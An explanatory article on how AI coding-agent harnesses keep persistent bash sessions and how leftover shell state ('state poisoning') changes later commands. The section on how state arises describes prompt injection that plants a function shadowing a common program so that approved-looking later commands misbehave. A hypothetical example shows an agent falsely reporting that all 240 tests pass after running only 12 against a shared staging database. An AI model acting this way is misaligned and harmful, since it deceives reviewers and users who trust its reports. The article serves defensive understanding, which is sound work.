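# State poisoning in persistent shell sessions used by AI agents

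## How does an agent keep one shell running between commands?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by requesting actions and reading the results. The model itself produces only text. According to *How tool use works*, a page in the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model emits a structured request, other software performs the operation, and the result goes into the conversation. This request is called a tool call. For an agent that writes software, a tool call is very often one shell command, such as `ls *.py` to list the Python files in a directory.

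The harness is the program that receives the request. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines it as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to wherever they should run. Bolin (2026) uses the same word in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In his account, the harness sends the model its instructions and the user's request, and the model returns either a final message or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

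An agent may also hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate model run with its own conversation context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own system prompt, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary of its work to the main conversation. The main agent therefore does not see the individual commands a subagent ran, which matters when they share a shell.

### The shell and the programs it starts

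A shell is a program that reads commands and carries them out. Most of the examples below use bash, a shell from the GNU Project, which develops free software. The project's *What is a shell?* describes a Unix shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language, with variables, flow control and functions (named blocks of commands). A running copy of bash is a process with its own memory. Until it exits, it keeps a current directory, a set of variables and other information that affects the commands it runs. The GNU Project calls this collection the shell's execution environment; "shell state" is a shorter name for it.

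Most commands run a separate program. When someone types `grep` or `python`, bash starts a new process and gives it a copy of certain values. Changes the process makes to its copy can't alter the shell. A smaller group of commands, called builtins, run inside the shell itself. The GNU Project's standard example is `cd`, which changes the current directory. If `cd` were a separate program, it would change its own directory and exit, leaving the shell's directory unchanged.

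Both people and agents confuse running a script with sourcing it. The command `bash setup.sh` runs the script in a new process, and any variables the script sets are lost when that process exits. The command `source setup.sh` runs the script in the current shell, so the variables and functions it defines remain available to later commands. Commands in parentheses run in a subshell, which is a copy of the shell process, so `(cd /tmp && ls)` doesn't change the original shell's working directory.

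The assignment `MODE=test` creates an ordinary shell variable, which bash can use but does not pass to the programs it starts. Running `export MODE` adds the variable to the environment, a list of name-value pairs that, according to the GNU Project, every command the shell executes inherits. An agent that exports a variable therefore changes the input to every program it starts from then on, including programs whose command lines never mention the variable. The form `MODE=test python run.py` puts the variable in the environment of that one command only.

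Whether a shell is interactive depends on how it starts. The GNU Project's *What is an Interactive Shell?* defines an interactive shell as one whose input and error output are both connected to terminals and which did not receive its commands as an argument, or one started with the option `-i`. The GNU Project's *Interactive Shell Behavior* lists some twenty ways it differs from a non-interactive shell. An interactive shell reads certain startup files, prints a prompt, runs any commands in the variable `PROMPT_COMMAND` before each prompt, and expands aliases (short names for longer commands) by default. It also keeps running after several kinds of error that end a non-interactive shell.

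### Anthropic's minimal session

Anthropic's *Bash tool* documents a tool that Claude uses to request shell commands and includes a small Python class, `BashSession`, that shows how a harness can handle those requests. The developer's application runs the shell, and Anthropic's servers keep no shell state between requests, so the application controls when the session starts and how long it lasts.

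The `BashSession` class starts one bash process and connects to it through pipes, which are one-way channels between processes. One pipe carries text to the shell's standard input, and another carries back its standard output and error messages, merged so that each error appears at the point where it occurred. Bash can read commands from standard input, a string or a file, according to Arch Linux's *BASH(1)*, a copy of the bash manual. `BashSession` uses standard input, and because a pipe is not a terminal, the shell is non-interactive.

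For each tool call the harness writes two lines into the pipe. With a shortened marker, they look like this:

```
cd /tmp && pwd
echo DONE_7f3a91
```

The first line is the model's command. The second makes the shell print a sentinel, a unique line that marks the end of the command's output. Without it, the harness couldn't tell a finished command from a slow one, because a pipe from a live process never reaches end-of-file. The harness collects the output line by line and stops at the sentinel. It generates a new random sentinel for each call, so ordinary output is very unlikely to contain it by chance. An earlier version of Anthropic's example had no sentinel and captured output with a ten-second timeout instead, so late output from a slow command could appear in the next command's result.

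The sentinel solves the timing problem, but it is also a command, sent through the same pipe and run in the same shell as the model's own. Bash stores the exit status of the latest command (a number, zero for success) in `$?`. By the time the model's next command arrives, the latest command is the harness's `echo`, so `$?` is zero even if the model's previous command failed. The tool result doesn't include the exit status either. When output doesn't end in a newline, as with `printf hello`, the sentinel lands on the same line as the end of the output, and the harness discards that line.

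Commands that read input cause more trouble, because a program that the shell starts in the foreground inherits the shell's standard input, which in this design is the pipe that carries the commands. Anthropic warns that a command waiting for input blocks the session because its sentinel never arrives, and therefore rules out the text editor `vim`, the pager `less` and password prompts. A bare `cat`, which copies its input to its output, instead reads the line with the `echo` and prints it as text. The harness finds the sentinel in that text and treats the command as finished. But `cat` is still running, so it reads the model's next command and prints it instead of executing it.

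Anthropic recommends a time limit for commands that hang, and its example uses 30 seconds. When the limit passes, the harness kills the shell and every process in its group, starts a new shell and returns an error to the model. The model can also request a restart by sending `restart: true` in place of a command. Either way, the new shell starts without the working directory, variables and functions set in the old one, but the restart doesn't change files on disk.

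In the example code, the error message after a timeout includes the fact that the command did not finish in time, but not that the session is new. A model that had moved to `/tmp` therefore gets no sign that it is no longer there. Anthropic describes a restarted session as one whose running processes are gone, but the class's `restart` method kills only the shell process, while the timeout routine kills the whole process group. A background server that writes its log to a file would therefore survive a restart that the model requested.

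### Terminal sessions and per-call shells

Some harnesses give the agent a terminal instead of a pair of pipes. They often use tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive in the background and lets other programs type into them and read their screens. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes one such harness, Terminus2. It sends each of the model's commands to tmux as keystrokes without waiting for the command to end, then captures a single increment of the screen, which does not include an exit status. Terminus2 can also run a command outside the terminal and get its return code, but this cannot recover the exit status of a command it typed into the terminal earlier.

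A shell that talks to a terminal is normally interactive, so it shows prompts, expands aliases and reads startup files. The agent can also use programs that expect a person at the keyboard. OpenHands, an open-source project for coding agents, documents a session in which the agent starts Python's interactive prompt, sends it a line of code, reads the answer and exits. The tool returns output to the agent when the terminal has stopped changing for a set time. This is only a guess that the command has finished, whereas a sentinel would signal it. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) examined the OpenHands code as it stood in July 2026 and found the same design, in which a persistent terminal runs one command at a time and the model uses a flag called `is_input` to send keystrokes to a program that is already running. What a line of text does in such a session depends on which program is reading the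 keyboard. After the agent runs `python3`, for example, Python reads the line `pwd` as an expression and returns an error.

A per-call shell avoids all this because the harness starts a new process for each tool call, typically with `bash -c`, which runs the commands in a string and then exits. The end of the process marks the end of the command, so the harness needs no sentinel, and the operating system reports the exit status. Codex's default shell tool, as Bolin prints it, spawns new processes and accepts a working directory and a time limit as parameters alongside the command, so the directory is visible in the request.

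A product's name doesn't reliably indicate which design it uses. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reproduces an OpenHands tool description in which each command runs with `bash -c`, although the OpenHands code from July has a persistent terminal. The description also includes advice to `cd` to the correct directory before running commands. If each call starts a new shell, this works only if the `cd` and the command are in the same call, or if the harness carries the directory over between calls.

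### Text, state and poisoning

The difference between these designs comes down to what a command's result depends on. Write *c* for the text of a command, *s* for the shell state before it, and *w* for everything outside the shell that the command can reach, such as files and the network. Running the command produces an output *r* and may change both the state and the world outside:

(*r*, *s*′, *w*′) = run(*c*, *s*, *w*)

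In a persistent shell, the state *s*′ that one call leaves becomes the starting state *s* of the next. In a per-call shell, the harness discards *s*′ after each call and starts the next from the same initial state *s*₀, or close to it.

Anthropic's example ends with two calls that show this. The first is `cd /tmp && pwd`, where `pwd` prints the current directory, and the second is `pwd` alone. If bash started in `/home/dev`, the calls go as follows.

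| Call | Command text | Directory before | Output | Directory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | `cd /tmp && pwd` | `/home/dev` | `/tmp` | `/tmp` |
| Second, same shell | `pwd` | `/tmp` | `/tmp` | `/tmp` |
| Second, new shell | `pwd` | `/home/dev` | `/home/dev` | discarded |

The second call is `pwd` in both versions, but its output differs, so the command alone isn't enough to predict what it will print. Anthropic presents this as the point of the tool, and it is for an agent that has just moved to `/tmp` and wants to work there. The agent framework LangChain is more cautious about its own persistent session. In its *DEFAULT_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, LangChain tells the model to confirm the working directory before running a command, prefer absolute paths, and avoid needless use of `cd` so that the session stays stable. In the notation above, the model should inspect *s* before relying on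 it and keep *s*′ close to *s*.

State poisoning occurs when an earlier command leaves shell state that makes a later command do something its text does not show. There is no sharp line between poisoned state and ordinary, useful state, because the difference depends on what whoever issues or reviews the later command expects. If the agent knows that it is in `/tmp`, then `rm -r build` deletes the directory it meant to delete. If it believes that it is in the project directory, the same command in the same state deletes the wrong one. Bash runs the command the same way in both cases and keeps no record of why a value was set. People who want to prevent the problem still have to distinguish these cases, because the remedy depends on how the state arose.

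Some poisoning is accidental. Claude can return several tool calls in one response, and Anthropic tells developers to run them in order in the same session. Suppose the calls are `cd build` and then `rm -r *`. If the directory `build` does not exist, `cd` fails and `rm` deletes files in the directory the shell was already in. The model generated both commands before receiving the result of either. If it had joined them as `cd build && rm -r *` in a single call, the shell would not have run `rm` after `cd` failed.

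In other cases the agent sets the state on purpose and then loses track of it. For example, it might export the address of a test database, then forty calls later run a program that reads the same variable but is meant to use a different database. Long tasks make such lapses more likely because harnesses shorten the conversation when it grows too large for the model. Codex, according to Bolin, replaces the conversation with a smaller list of items that represents it. Codex's default tool starts new processes, so an exported variable would not persist there. But a harness that shortened conversations and also used a persistent shell could drop the `export` command from the model's context while the variable stayed set in the shell.

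Finally, the state may come from instructions that somebody planted in content the agent read, such as a README file, a web page or a bug report. This attack is called prompt injection. *Scaling Managed Agents* discusses a version in which credentials sat in the same container as the code that Claude generated, so an attacker had only to convince Claude to read its own environment. In that attack, the attacker asks for the harmful command directly. With state poisoning, the attacker can ask for something that looks more ordinary, such as a setup step that defines a function with the name of a common program. The harm then comes from a later command that the agent writes for legitimate reasons and that a reviewer who sees only its text would approve.

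## What carries over from one command to the next?

A function that shares its name with a common program is one of many things that can carry over from one command to the next. *The GNU Bash Reference Manual* (Free Software Foundation, 2026), under *Command Execution Environment*, lists open files, the working directory, the mask that limits permissions on new files, traps, variables, functions, options and aliases. *Shell environment and subshells*, the corresponding page for the yash shell, adds resource limits and background jobs, which a bash process also has. The details below follow the bash manual, which describes version 5.3. Older versions lack a few of the options.

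### Variables and functions

When bash starts, it creates a variable for every name in its inherited environment and marks each one for export, according to GNU. A plain assignment can therefore affect other programs even without `export`. For example, if the harness started the shell with `DATABASE_URL` in its environment, `DATABASE_URL=test.db` changes the value that every later program receives. If the name is new to the shell, other programs don't receive the variable until a command exports it.

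Two options of the builtin `set` change what goes into the environment. After `set -a`, bash exports every variable or function that a command creates or modifies. People use this to load a settings file, as in `set -a; source .env`, and if they leave out the closing `set +a`, all later assignments go into the environment as well. With the rarer option `-k`, bash puts every argument that looks like an assignment into the command's environment instead of passing it as an argument. The command `make DEBUG=1` then runs `make` without an argument and with `DEBUG` in its environment. An argument normally overrides a value set in the Makefile, but an environment variable does not, so if the Makefile sets `DEBUG` itself, the build uses the wrong value.

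Some variables also affect the shell's own commands. `cd` without an argument goes to the directory in `HOME`, and `cd build` looks for `build` in any directories listed in `CDPATH`. `OPTIND` records how far the builtin `getopts` has parsed a command's options. Bash sets it to 1 when a shell starts and, as GNU warns, doesn't reset it between uses in the same shell. Suppose an agent defines a function that parses its options with `getopts` and calls it twice with `-v`. Unless the function resets `OPTIND` or makes it local, the second call starts after the `-v` and ignores it. This doesn't happen to a script that runs in a new process each time.

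A variable can also become read-only. After `readonly MODE=test` in bash, `MODE` cannot be changed or unset until the shell ends. If the variable is also exported, child processes receive its value without the readonly attribute, so they can change their own copies.

Functions stay in memory, as variables do. Calling a function doesn't start a new process, as GNU's *Shell Functions* explains, so a `cd` or an option change inside the function affects the session that called it. Variables and functions have separate sets of names. If a variable and a function are both called `deploy`, `unset deploy` removes the variable and leaves the function in place. Only `unset -f deploy` is sure to refer to the function.

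### How bash resolves a command name

When an agent sends `git status`, bash resolves the name `git` in the order below. The first step comes from GNU's *Aliases* and the rest from GNU's *Command Search and Execution*.

1. While reading the line, bash checks whether `git` is an alias. If so, it replaces the word with the alias's text, which may contain any valid shell input, including several commands.
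2. Bash looks for a function called `git` and runs it if it exists.
3. Bash looks for a builtin of that name.
4. Bash checks a table of programs it has already located.
5. Bash searches the directories in the variable `PATH` in order, and takes the first executable file called `git`.

If bash cannot find a command, it calls `command_not_found_handle` if that function is defined. Otherwise it prints an error and returns exit status 127.

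An earlier command can interfere with every step of how bash processes a later one, starting with alias expansion. Bash reads at least one complete line before executing any of it, so an alias doesn't affect other commands on the line that defines it. It takes effect from the next line, which for an agent often means the next tool call. Bash also expands aliases when it reads a function's definition, so the function keeps the alias text from that time. If `rm` was an alias for `rm -f` when bash read the definition, `unalias rm` leaves `rm -f` inside the function. If an alias's value ends in a space, bash also checks the next word for aliases. With `alias sudo='sudo '`, `sudo ls` also expands any alias for `ls`.

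Bash looks up functions before builtins, so a function can replace `cd`, `echo` or `pwd`. The builtins themselves are hard to alter, but `enable -n` switches one off, and bash then looks for a program with that name.

To save time, bash keeps a table of the locations of programs it has run, which the builtin `hash` displays and edits. The command `hash -p /tmp/tools/git git` makes bash use `/tmp/tools/git` for `git` without any search, and it leaves `PATH` unchanged. If the agent then runs `which git`, it will usually get the ordinary location, because on most systems `which` is a separate program that reads `PATH` but has no access to the shell's table. The builtin `type` does report the remembered location, and it also reports aliases and functions.

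The command locations that bash remembers can go out of date even if nobody tampers with them. If a program moves, bash tries the old path and fails, unless the `checkhash` option is on, which makes bash search `PATH` again. According to O'Reilly's *bash Pocket Reference*, any assignment to `PATH`, even `PATH=$PATH`, clears all the remembered locations.

Bash searches the directories in `PATH` in order, so adding a directory at the front can change which programs many commands run. If `PATH` contains a relative entry such as `.`, the result also depends on the working directory. When the search finds nothing, Bash calls `command_not_found_handle` if that function is defined, and otherwise returns 127, the exit status for a missing command. If an earlier command defined a handler that returns zero, a misspelled command appears to succeed. Bash runs the handler in a separate execution environment,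 so the handler can't change the shell's variables, but it can change files.

According to GNU, the shell skips the search when a command name contains a slash, as in `/usr/bin/git`. An agent that writes the full path avoids most of these problems, but the program still inherits the session's working directory and exported variables.

### Traps and options

A trap is a command that bash stores and runs when a certain event occurs. Some events are signals, which are short messages the operating system delivers to a process, for example to ask it to stop. Bash adds events of its own:

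- An `EXIT` trap runs when the shell exits. Scripts often use it to delete temporary files. In a persistent shell it waits until the session ends, which may be many tool calls later.
- An `ERR` trap runs when a command fails, with exceptions for failures that the surrounding code tests, such as the condition of an `if` or the left side of `||`.
- A `DEBUG` trap runs before every simple command. In a session that uses a sentinel, this includes the harness's own `echo`.

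Bash keeps one trap command for each event, so a later `EXIT` trap replaces the earlier one. If the command is in single quotes, Bash expands its variables when the trap runs. After `trap 'rm -r "$tmp"' EXIT`, `rm` deletes whatever path `tmp` holds when the session ends.

A `DEBUG` trap can block commands as well as observe them. GNU's *The Shopt Builtin* documents `extdebug`, a debugger option that makes bash skip the next command if the trap returns a non-zero value. A sourced file can also set a trap that stays in place afterwards. Bash normally switches off an existing `DEBUG` trap while it sources a file and then restores it, but if the file sets a new `DEBUG` trap, bash keeps the new one.

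Options change how bash runs commands. Bash splits them between two builtins, `set` and `shopt`, mostly for historical reasons. GNU's *The Set Builtin* describes the options that scripts often turn on for safety. With `set -e`, the shell exits when a command fails, subject to the same exceptions as the `ERR` trap. With `set -u`, it treats the use of an unset variable as an error. With `set -o pipefail`, a pipeline (a chain of commands in which each one's output becomes the next one's input) fails if any command in it fails, whereas by default it fails only if the last one does.

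Shell options such as `set -e` suit a script because they last only as long as the script's process. In a persistent session, they stay on after the command that set them. If an agent begins a command with `set -e`, its shell will exit at the next unhandled failure, which may be a `grep` in a later call that finds no match and returns 1.

Other options change what a command acts on. Bash normally expands `*` to all file names that don't begin with a dot. After `shopt -s dotglob`, `rm -r *` also deletes `.git`. If no file matches `*.log`, bash normally passes the pattern to the command unchanged, and `ls *.log` returns an error. After `shopt -s nullglob`, bash removes the pattern, so the same command lists the current directory. `set -f` turns off file name expansion, and `set -C` stops `>` from overwriting an existing file.

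Most options are easy to reverse. For example, `set +f` undoes `set -f`, and `shopt -u dotglob` undoes `shopt -s dotglob`. The two exceptions are `set -r`, which starts a restricted mode that can't be switched off in that shell, and `set -n`, which makes a non-interactive shell read later commands without executing them, including `set +n`. In a pipe-fed session, the sentinel never appears after `set -n`, so the harness waits until its time limit.

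### Directory, permissions, limits and open files

Every Unix process, shell or not, has several kinds of state, the most familiar being its working directory. Each successful `cd` also saves the previous directory in `OLDPWD`. `cd -` returns to that directory, so its destination depends entirely on an earlier command. `set -P` changes how `cd ..` treats symbolic links, which are names that point to other files or directories. In GNU's example, `/usr/sys` is a link to `/usr/local/sys`. After `cd /usr/sys`, `cd ..` normally leads to `/usr`, but it leads to `/usr/local` if `set -P` was run before both commands.

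The builtin `umask` sets the file creation mask, a set of permissions that the system withholds from new files and directories. With a mask of 022, a new directory gets the permissions 755, so everyone can read it but only its owner can write to it. An agent might set 077 before it creates a private key, so that other users can't read the key. Unless the agent changes the mask back, other users can't read the files it creates later either, and a web server running under another account may fail to open them.

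Resource limits cap what a process may use, such as memory, open files or the size of a file it writes. Bash sets them with `ulimit`. By default, `ulimit -n 256` lowers both the soft limit, which is the one in force, and the hard limit, which caps the soft one. A process without special privileges can't raise a hard limit, so a session that lowers one can't undo the change, which lasts until the shell ends, much like a readonly variable.

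Finally, the shell's open files carry over. The builtin `exec` replaces the shell with another program if it is given a command, as in `exec python run.py`, and the session's shell is then gone. If it is given only a redirection, as in `exec > build.log`, it changes where the shell's own output goes from then on. Undoing the redirection normally requires a saved copy of the original output. For example, `exec 3>&1` saves the output as file descriptor 3 before the redirection, and `exec >&3` restores it afterward. In Anthropic's example session, error messages share a pipe with the output, so `exec >&2` also restores the output if errors still go to that pipe.

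### What interactive mode changes

Whether bash uses some of this state depends on how the harness started the shell. A shell that reads from a pipe stores aliases but doesn't expand them unless a command turns on the `expand_aliases` option. It also stores the value of `PROMPT_COMMAND` but never runs it, because the shell prints no prompt. A shell in a terminal expands aliases and runs `PROMPT_COMMAND` by default. The command `alias python=python3` can therefore have no effect in one harness's persistent shell and change every later `python` command in another's.

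`PROMPT_COMMAND` matters for an agent in a terminal because it runs in the current shell and can change variables or the working directory before the agent's next command starts. The prompt text in `PS1` can also contain commands, since bash by default expands command substitutions there. Bash replaces a command substitution, written `$(...)`, with the output of the command inside it. That command runs in a subshell, so it can't change the session's variables, but it can still write files or use the network. `PS0` works similarly, except that bash expands it after reading a command and before executing it.

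Interactive mode also turns on history expansion, which lets a person repeat earlier commands with an exclamation mark; `!git`, for example, stands for the most recent command that began with `git`. Bash expands these even inside double quotes. `echo "stop!now"` works in a shell that reads from a pipe, but in a terminal bash looks for an earlier command that began with `now` and reports an error if there is none.

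Interactive and non-interactive shells also respond differently to errors. The GNU Project lists several errors after which an interactive shell continues, including a syntax error, a failed `exec`, and an unset variable under `set -u`. A non-interactive shell exits in these cases. A stray parenthesis in the model's command can therefore end a pipe-fed session and discard its state, while a shell in a terminal prints an error and waits for the next line. However, if a command or startup file sets the variable `TMOUT` to 300, the terminal shell exits when no command arrives within 300 seconds of the prompt. A slow model or a long wait for human approval can exceed that limit.

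A harness that uses pipes can still get all this behaviour by passing `-i` to bash. When an agent runs a script with `bash build.sh`, the script gets its own shell, which is non-interactive by GNU's definition even inside a terminal. The agent can check the mode by printing `$-`, which includes `i` in an interactive shell.

### What programs and subshells inherit

When bash starts a program, the program inherits the shell's open files, working directory, file creation mask, resource limits and exported variables. It doesn't inherit unexported variables, aliases, remembered command locations or traps that run a command. It does inherit ignored signals. After `trap '' TERM`, the shell and every program it starts ignore SIGTERM, the signal used to request termination. If one of those programs is another bash, the new shell can't reset the signal. A harness that later tries to stop such a program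 with SIGTERM will get no response and has to use a signal that no process can ignore.

The environment holds only text, so `export -f git` exports the shell function `git` by storing its definition as text under a special name. Python and most other programs ignore this definition but pass it on to the programs they start. If Python starts a bash script, the script will define the function and use it instead of the program `git`.

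Some exported variables affect a new bash more broadly. According to GNU's *Bash Variables*, if `BASH_ENV` names a file, each bash script reads that file before its own first line, and the file can define functions, traps or options. Options don't normally reach child shells, but bash lists its active ones in two variables, `SHELLOPTS` for `set` and `BASHOPTS` for `shopt`. If a command exports `BASHOPTS`, a new bash turns on every option in it before reading any startup file, according to the same page. GNU's description of privileged mode, `bash -p`, lists such influences, because in that mode bash doesn't import functions and ignores `BASH_ENV`, `SHELLOPTS`, `BASHOPTS`, `CDPATH` and `GLOBIGNORE` (a list of file names for `*` to leave out).

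None of this works in the other direction, although a program can change a file that the shell later reads.

A subshell inherits nearly all of its parent shell's state, including unexported variables and functions. Bash resets traps that run a command to their original behaviour, although the options `-E` and `-T` let the subshell keep some of them. Bash also turns off `set -e` inside command substitutions unless the option `inherit_errexit` or POSIX mode (a setting for closer agreement with the Unix standard) is on. Changes a subshell makes to its own state disappear when it ends.

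Bash also creates subshells where there are no parentheses. It uses them for command substitutions, commands that end in `&`, and builtins in a pipeline, with a possible exception for the pipeline's last command. Agents often add `| tail -5` to a command to shorten its output, which is harmless for a separate program such as `make`. But `source setup.sh | tail -5` runs the setup in a subshell, so the agent sees the usual messages even though the variables the script set are gone. `cd build && make | tail -5` does move the session to `build`, because only `make` and `tail` are in the pipeline.

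The exception for the last command applies only when the `lastpipe` option is on and job control is off. Job control lets a person move programs between foreground and background. Under these settings, `git rev-parse HEAD | read commit` stores the result in the session's variable `commit`. Interactive shells turn on job control by default, so `lastpipe` has no effect in a terminal and `commit` stays as it was.

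Job control also affects what a background program reads. According to the GNU Project, when job control is off, bash connects the standard input of a command that ends in `&` to an empty file. A server that an agent starts this way in a pipe-fed session therefore can't read the agent's next command as input, whereas a foreground `cat` would.

### Taking a virtual environment apart

A Python virtual environment shows how several kinds of state work together. It is a directory with its own Python interpreter and packages, so that one project's libraries don't interfere with another's. An agent typically creates one at `/work/.venv` and then runs `source /work/.venv/bin/activate`. Activation changes only the current shell, not the environment on disk.

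Debian's *activate*, the script from its package for Python 3.14.2, first defines a function called `deactivate`. It then calls that function with the argument `nondestructive`, which undoes any earlier activation but keeps the function. Next it exports `VIRTUAL_ENV` with the path `/work/.venv`, and changes the search path:

```
_OLD_VIRTUAL_PATH="$PATH"
PATH="/work/.venv/bin:$PATH"
export PATH
```

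From here on `python` and `pip` normally resolve to the programs in `/work/.venv/bin`. The script also exports `VIRTUAL_ENV_PROMPT`, which holds the environment's name. If `PYTHONHOME` has a value, the script saves it and unsets the variable, which tells Python where its standard library is. Unless `VIRTUAL_ENV_DISABLE_PROMPT` has a value, the script saves the prompt, `PS1`, puts the environment's name in front of it and exports the result. The script's last line, `hash -r`, empties the table of remembered programs so that bash won't keep using an older `python`.

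`PATH` comes last in the lookup order, so activation has no effect on an alias or function called `python`. In that case `VIRTUAL_ENV` suggests that the environment is in use while a different interpreter runs. The variable can also be unset while the environment is in use. Sajip points out in *venv*, Python's documentation for virtual environments, that an environment can be used without activating it, so `VIRTUAL_ENV` isn't a reliable sign. He recommends checking instead whether the interpreter's `sys.prefix` differs from its `sys.base_prefix`.

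The function `deactivate` reverses most of this. It restores the saved `PATH` and `PYTHONHOME`, clears the program table, unsets `VIRTUAL_ENV` and `VIRTUAL_ENV_PROMPT`, and deletes itself. But it replaces the whole `PATH` with the copy made at activation, so if the agent has added `/work/tools` since then, that entry is lost.

Deactivating a virtual environment can also leave an exported `PS1` behind. A non-interactive bash has no `PS1`, so in a pipe-fed session the activation script saves an empty value and sets `PS1` to the environment's name. `deactivate` restores the saved value only if it isn't empty, so `PS1` still contains that name afterwards. This is harmless in a shell without a prompt.

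A child process inherits only part of the shell's state. If the agent runs `bash build.sh` after activating a virtual environment, the script inherits `PATH` and `VIRTUAL_ENV`, so it uses the environment's Python. It doesn't inherit `deactivate` or `_OLD_VIRTUAL_PATH`, because the activation script exports neither. A call to `deactivate` inside `build.sh` fails with status 127, and the rest of the script keeps using the environment.

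Sajip notes that anyone, including an agent, can call the interpreter by its full path instead of activating the virtual environment, as in `/work/.venv/bin/python -m pytest`. No earlier call then has to prepare the shell. Activation still helps if a test runs `python` without a path, because `PATH` determines which interpreter starts, and without activation that is usually the system's Python.

### The kinds of state compared

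The last column of the table lists how to remove or reverse each kind of state within the running shell. If the only entry is the end of the shell, the harness has to start a new shell to clear that state.

| Kind of state | How a command sets it | Needs interactive mode? | Do child processes inherit it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexported variable | `X=1` | No | No | `unset X` |
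| Exported variable | `export X=1` | No | Yes | `unset X`; `export -n X` only stops inheritance |
| Readonly variable | `readonly X=1` | No | Only the value, and only if exported | The end of the shell |
| Function | `f () { ...; }` | No | Only after `export -f f`, and only bash uses it | `unset -f f`, unless readonly |
| Alias | `alias x=...` | Yes, or `expand_aliases` | No | `unalias x` |
| Trap that runs a command | `trap '...' EXIT`, `ERR` or `DEBUG` | No | No | `trap - EXIT`, and so on |
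| Ignored signal | `trap '' TERM` | No | Yes | `trap - TERM` in the shell that set it |
| `PROMPT_COMMAND` | Assignment | Yes | Only if exported, and only an interactive bash runs it | `unset PROMPT_COMMAND` |
| Option of `set` | `set -f` | No | Only through an exported `SHELLOPTS` | `set +f`; for `-r`, and for `-n` in a non-interactive shell, the end of the shell |
| Option of `shopt` | `shopt -s nullglob` | For most, no | Only through an exported `BASHOPTS` | `shopt -u nullglob` |
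| Redirection | `exec > file` | No | Yes | A second `exec`, usually from a saved copy |
| Remembered program location | Running the program, or `hash -p` | No | No | `hash -r`, or any assignment to `PATH` |
| File creation mask | `umask 077` | No | Yes | `umask` with the old value |
| Resource limit | `ulimit -n 256` | No | Yes | For a lowered hard limit without privileges, the end of the shell |
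| Working directory | `cd`, `pushd`, `popd` | No | Yes | Another `cd` |

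## How can an earlier step change what a later command does?

A different working directory, one exported variable and one function can together lead an agent to report that a program passes its tests when it doesn't. The following example is hypothetical and relies only on the ordinary behaviour of bash and of pytest, a program that finds and runs tests written in Python.

### Twelve tests out of 240

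An agent works on an online shop in `/work/shop`, which has 240 tests. Sixty of them cover billing and are in `/work/shop/billing/tests`. Twelve of the billing tests run quickly and are in `/work/shop/billing/tests/quick`. All the tests use the database at the address in `DATABASE_URL`, or a local test database on the agent's machine if that variable isn't set.

The harness works like Anthropic's `BashSession`, except that its sentinel command, `echo DONE_7f3a91 $?`, also prints the exit status, which the harness passes to the model.

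The user first asks about a refund that comes out wrong only with data from the staging database, a shared copy of the live system on which the team tries out changes. The agent enters the billing directory and exports the staging address. It expects to run the quick tests many times, so it also defines a function:

```
pytest() { command pytest -q tests/quick "$@"; }
```

The word `command` makes bash ignore functions, so the function starts the real pytest instead of calling itself. The option `-q` shortens the output, and `"$@"` passes on any arguments. The agent then finds the bug and fixes it.

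About twenty calls later, the user asks the agent to change the shipping costs and check whether the full test suite still passes. The agent edits the shipping code and runs `pytest`.

| Call | Command text | Output | Exit status | Directory afterwards | `DATABASE_URL` afterwards | What `pytest` means afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cd billing` | None | 0 | `/work/shop/billing` | Not set | The program |
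| 2 | `export DATABASE_URL=postgres://staging/shop` | None | 0 | `/work/shop/billing` | Staging | The program |
| 3 | The function definition | None | 0 | `/work/shop/billing` | Staging | The function |
| 4–29 | Edits and quick test runs | Various | Various | `/work/shop/billing` | Staging | The function |
| 30 | `pytest` | `12 passed` | 0 | `/work/shop/billing` | Staging | The function |

The agent ran only 12 of the 240 tests, none of which covers shipping, but it reports that all 240 pass. The exit status was correct because those 12 did pass. They also ran against staging, where they may have left test orders among the data that the rest of the team uses.

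In per-call shells, the first three calls have no lasting effect. Each new shell starts in `/work/shop` without a `DATABASE_URL`, and call 30 runs the real pytest there, with all 240 tests using the local database. If the shipping change broke two of them, the output is `2 failed, 238 passed`, the exit status is 1, and the agent knows it has more work to do.

Starting a new shell for each call would also have changed calls 4 to 29. A plain `pytest` in those calls would have run the whole suite on the local database, where the refund bug doesn't appear. The agent would have had to include the directory, the address and the test folder in every call.

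The three pieces of state also affect one another, as the results of call 30 show when only some of them are present.

| State left from earlier calls | What `pytest` runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 tests, local database | 2 failed, exit status 1 |
| Directory only | 60 billing tests, local database | 60 passed, exit status 0 |
| Variable only | 240 tests, staging database | At least the same 2 failures |
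| Function only | Nothing, because `/work/shop/tests/quick` doesn't exist | Error, exit status 4 |
| All three | 12 tests, staging database | 12 passed, exit status 0 |

The function contains a relative path, so on its own it would have failed with an error naming the missing folder, and the agent would probably have remembered the function then. But the path exists in the working directory left over from call 1, so the function runs without an error.

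### Names, settings and paths

Earlier state can make a name in the command resolve to something else, as `pytest` did in call 30, because bash looks for a function before it searches for a program. A replaced name can also stop a valid command from working. An undated bug report, *`cd: function definition file not found` in agent shell*, describes this in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent's shell, zsh, held an empty placeholder function called `cd` and could not find the file that should have contained its definition, so valid commands such as `cd /some/dir && pnpm lint` failed. In *Commands on cursor cli dont work*, thelost reports a similar fault in Cursor's command-line version, where bash could not find a helper function called `__zsh_like_cd` and returned exit status 127. Neither report traces the fault to an earlier command from the agent, and the first attributes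 it to the way Cursor sets up the shell. Both faults produced an error message immediately, but a replacement that works, like the `pytest` function, gives no such warning.

An earlier step can also change the settings that the right program reads. Even if call 30 had started the real pytest by its full path, the tests would still have gone to the staging database, because a program inherits exported variables however the shell finds it. Correcting a settings file may not help either, because libraries that load variables from a `.env` file commonly don't overwrite variables that are already set in the environment. An agent could write the local database's address into `.env`, run the tests again and still connect to staging.

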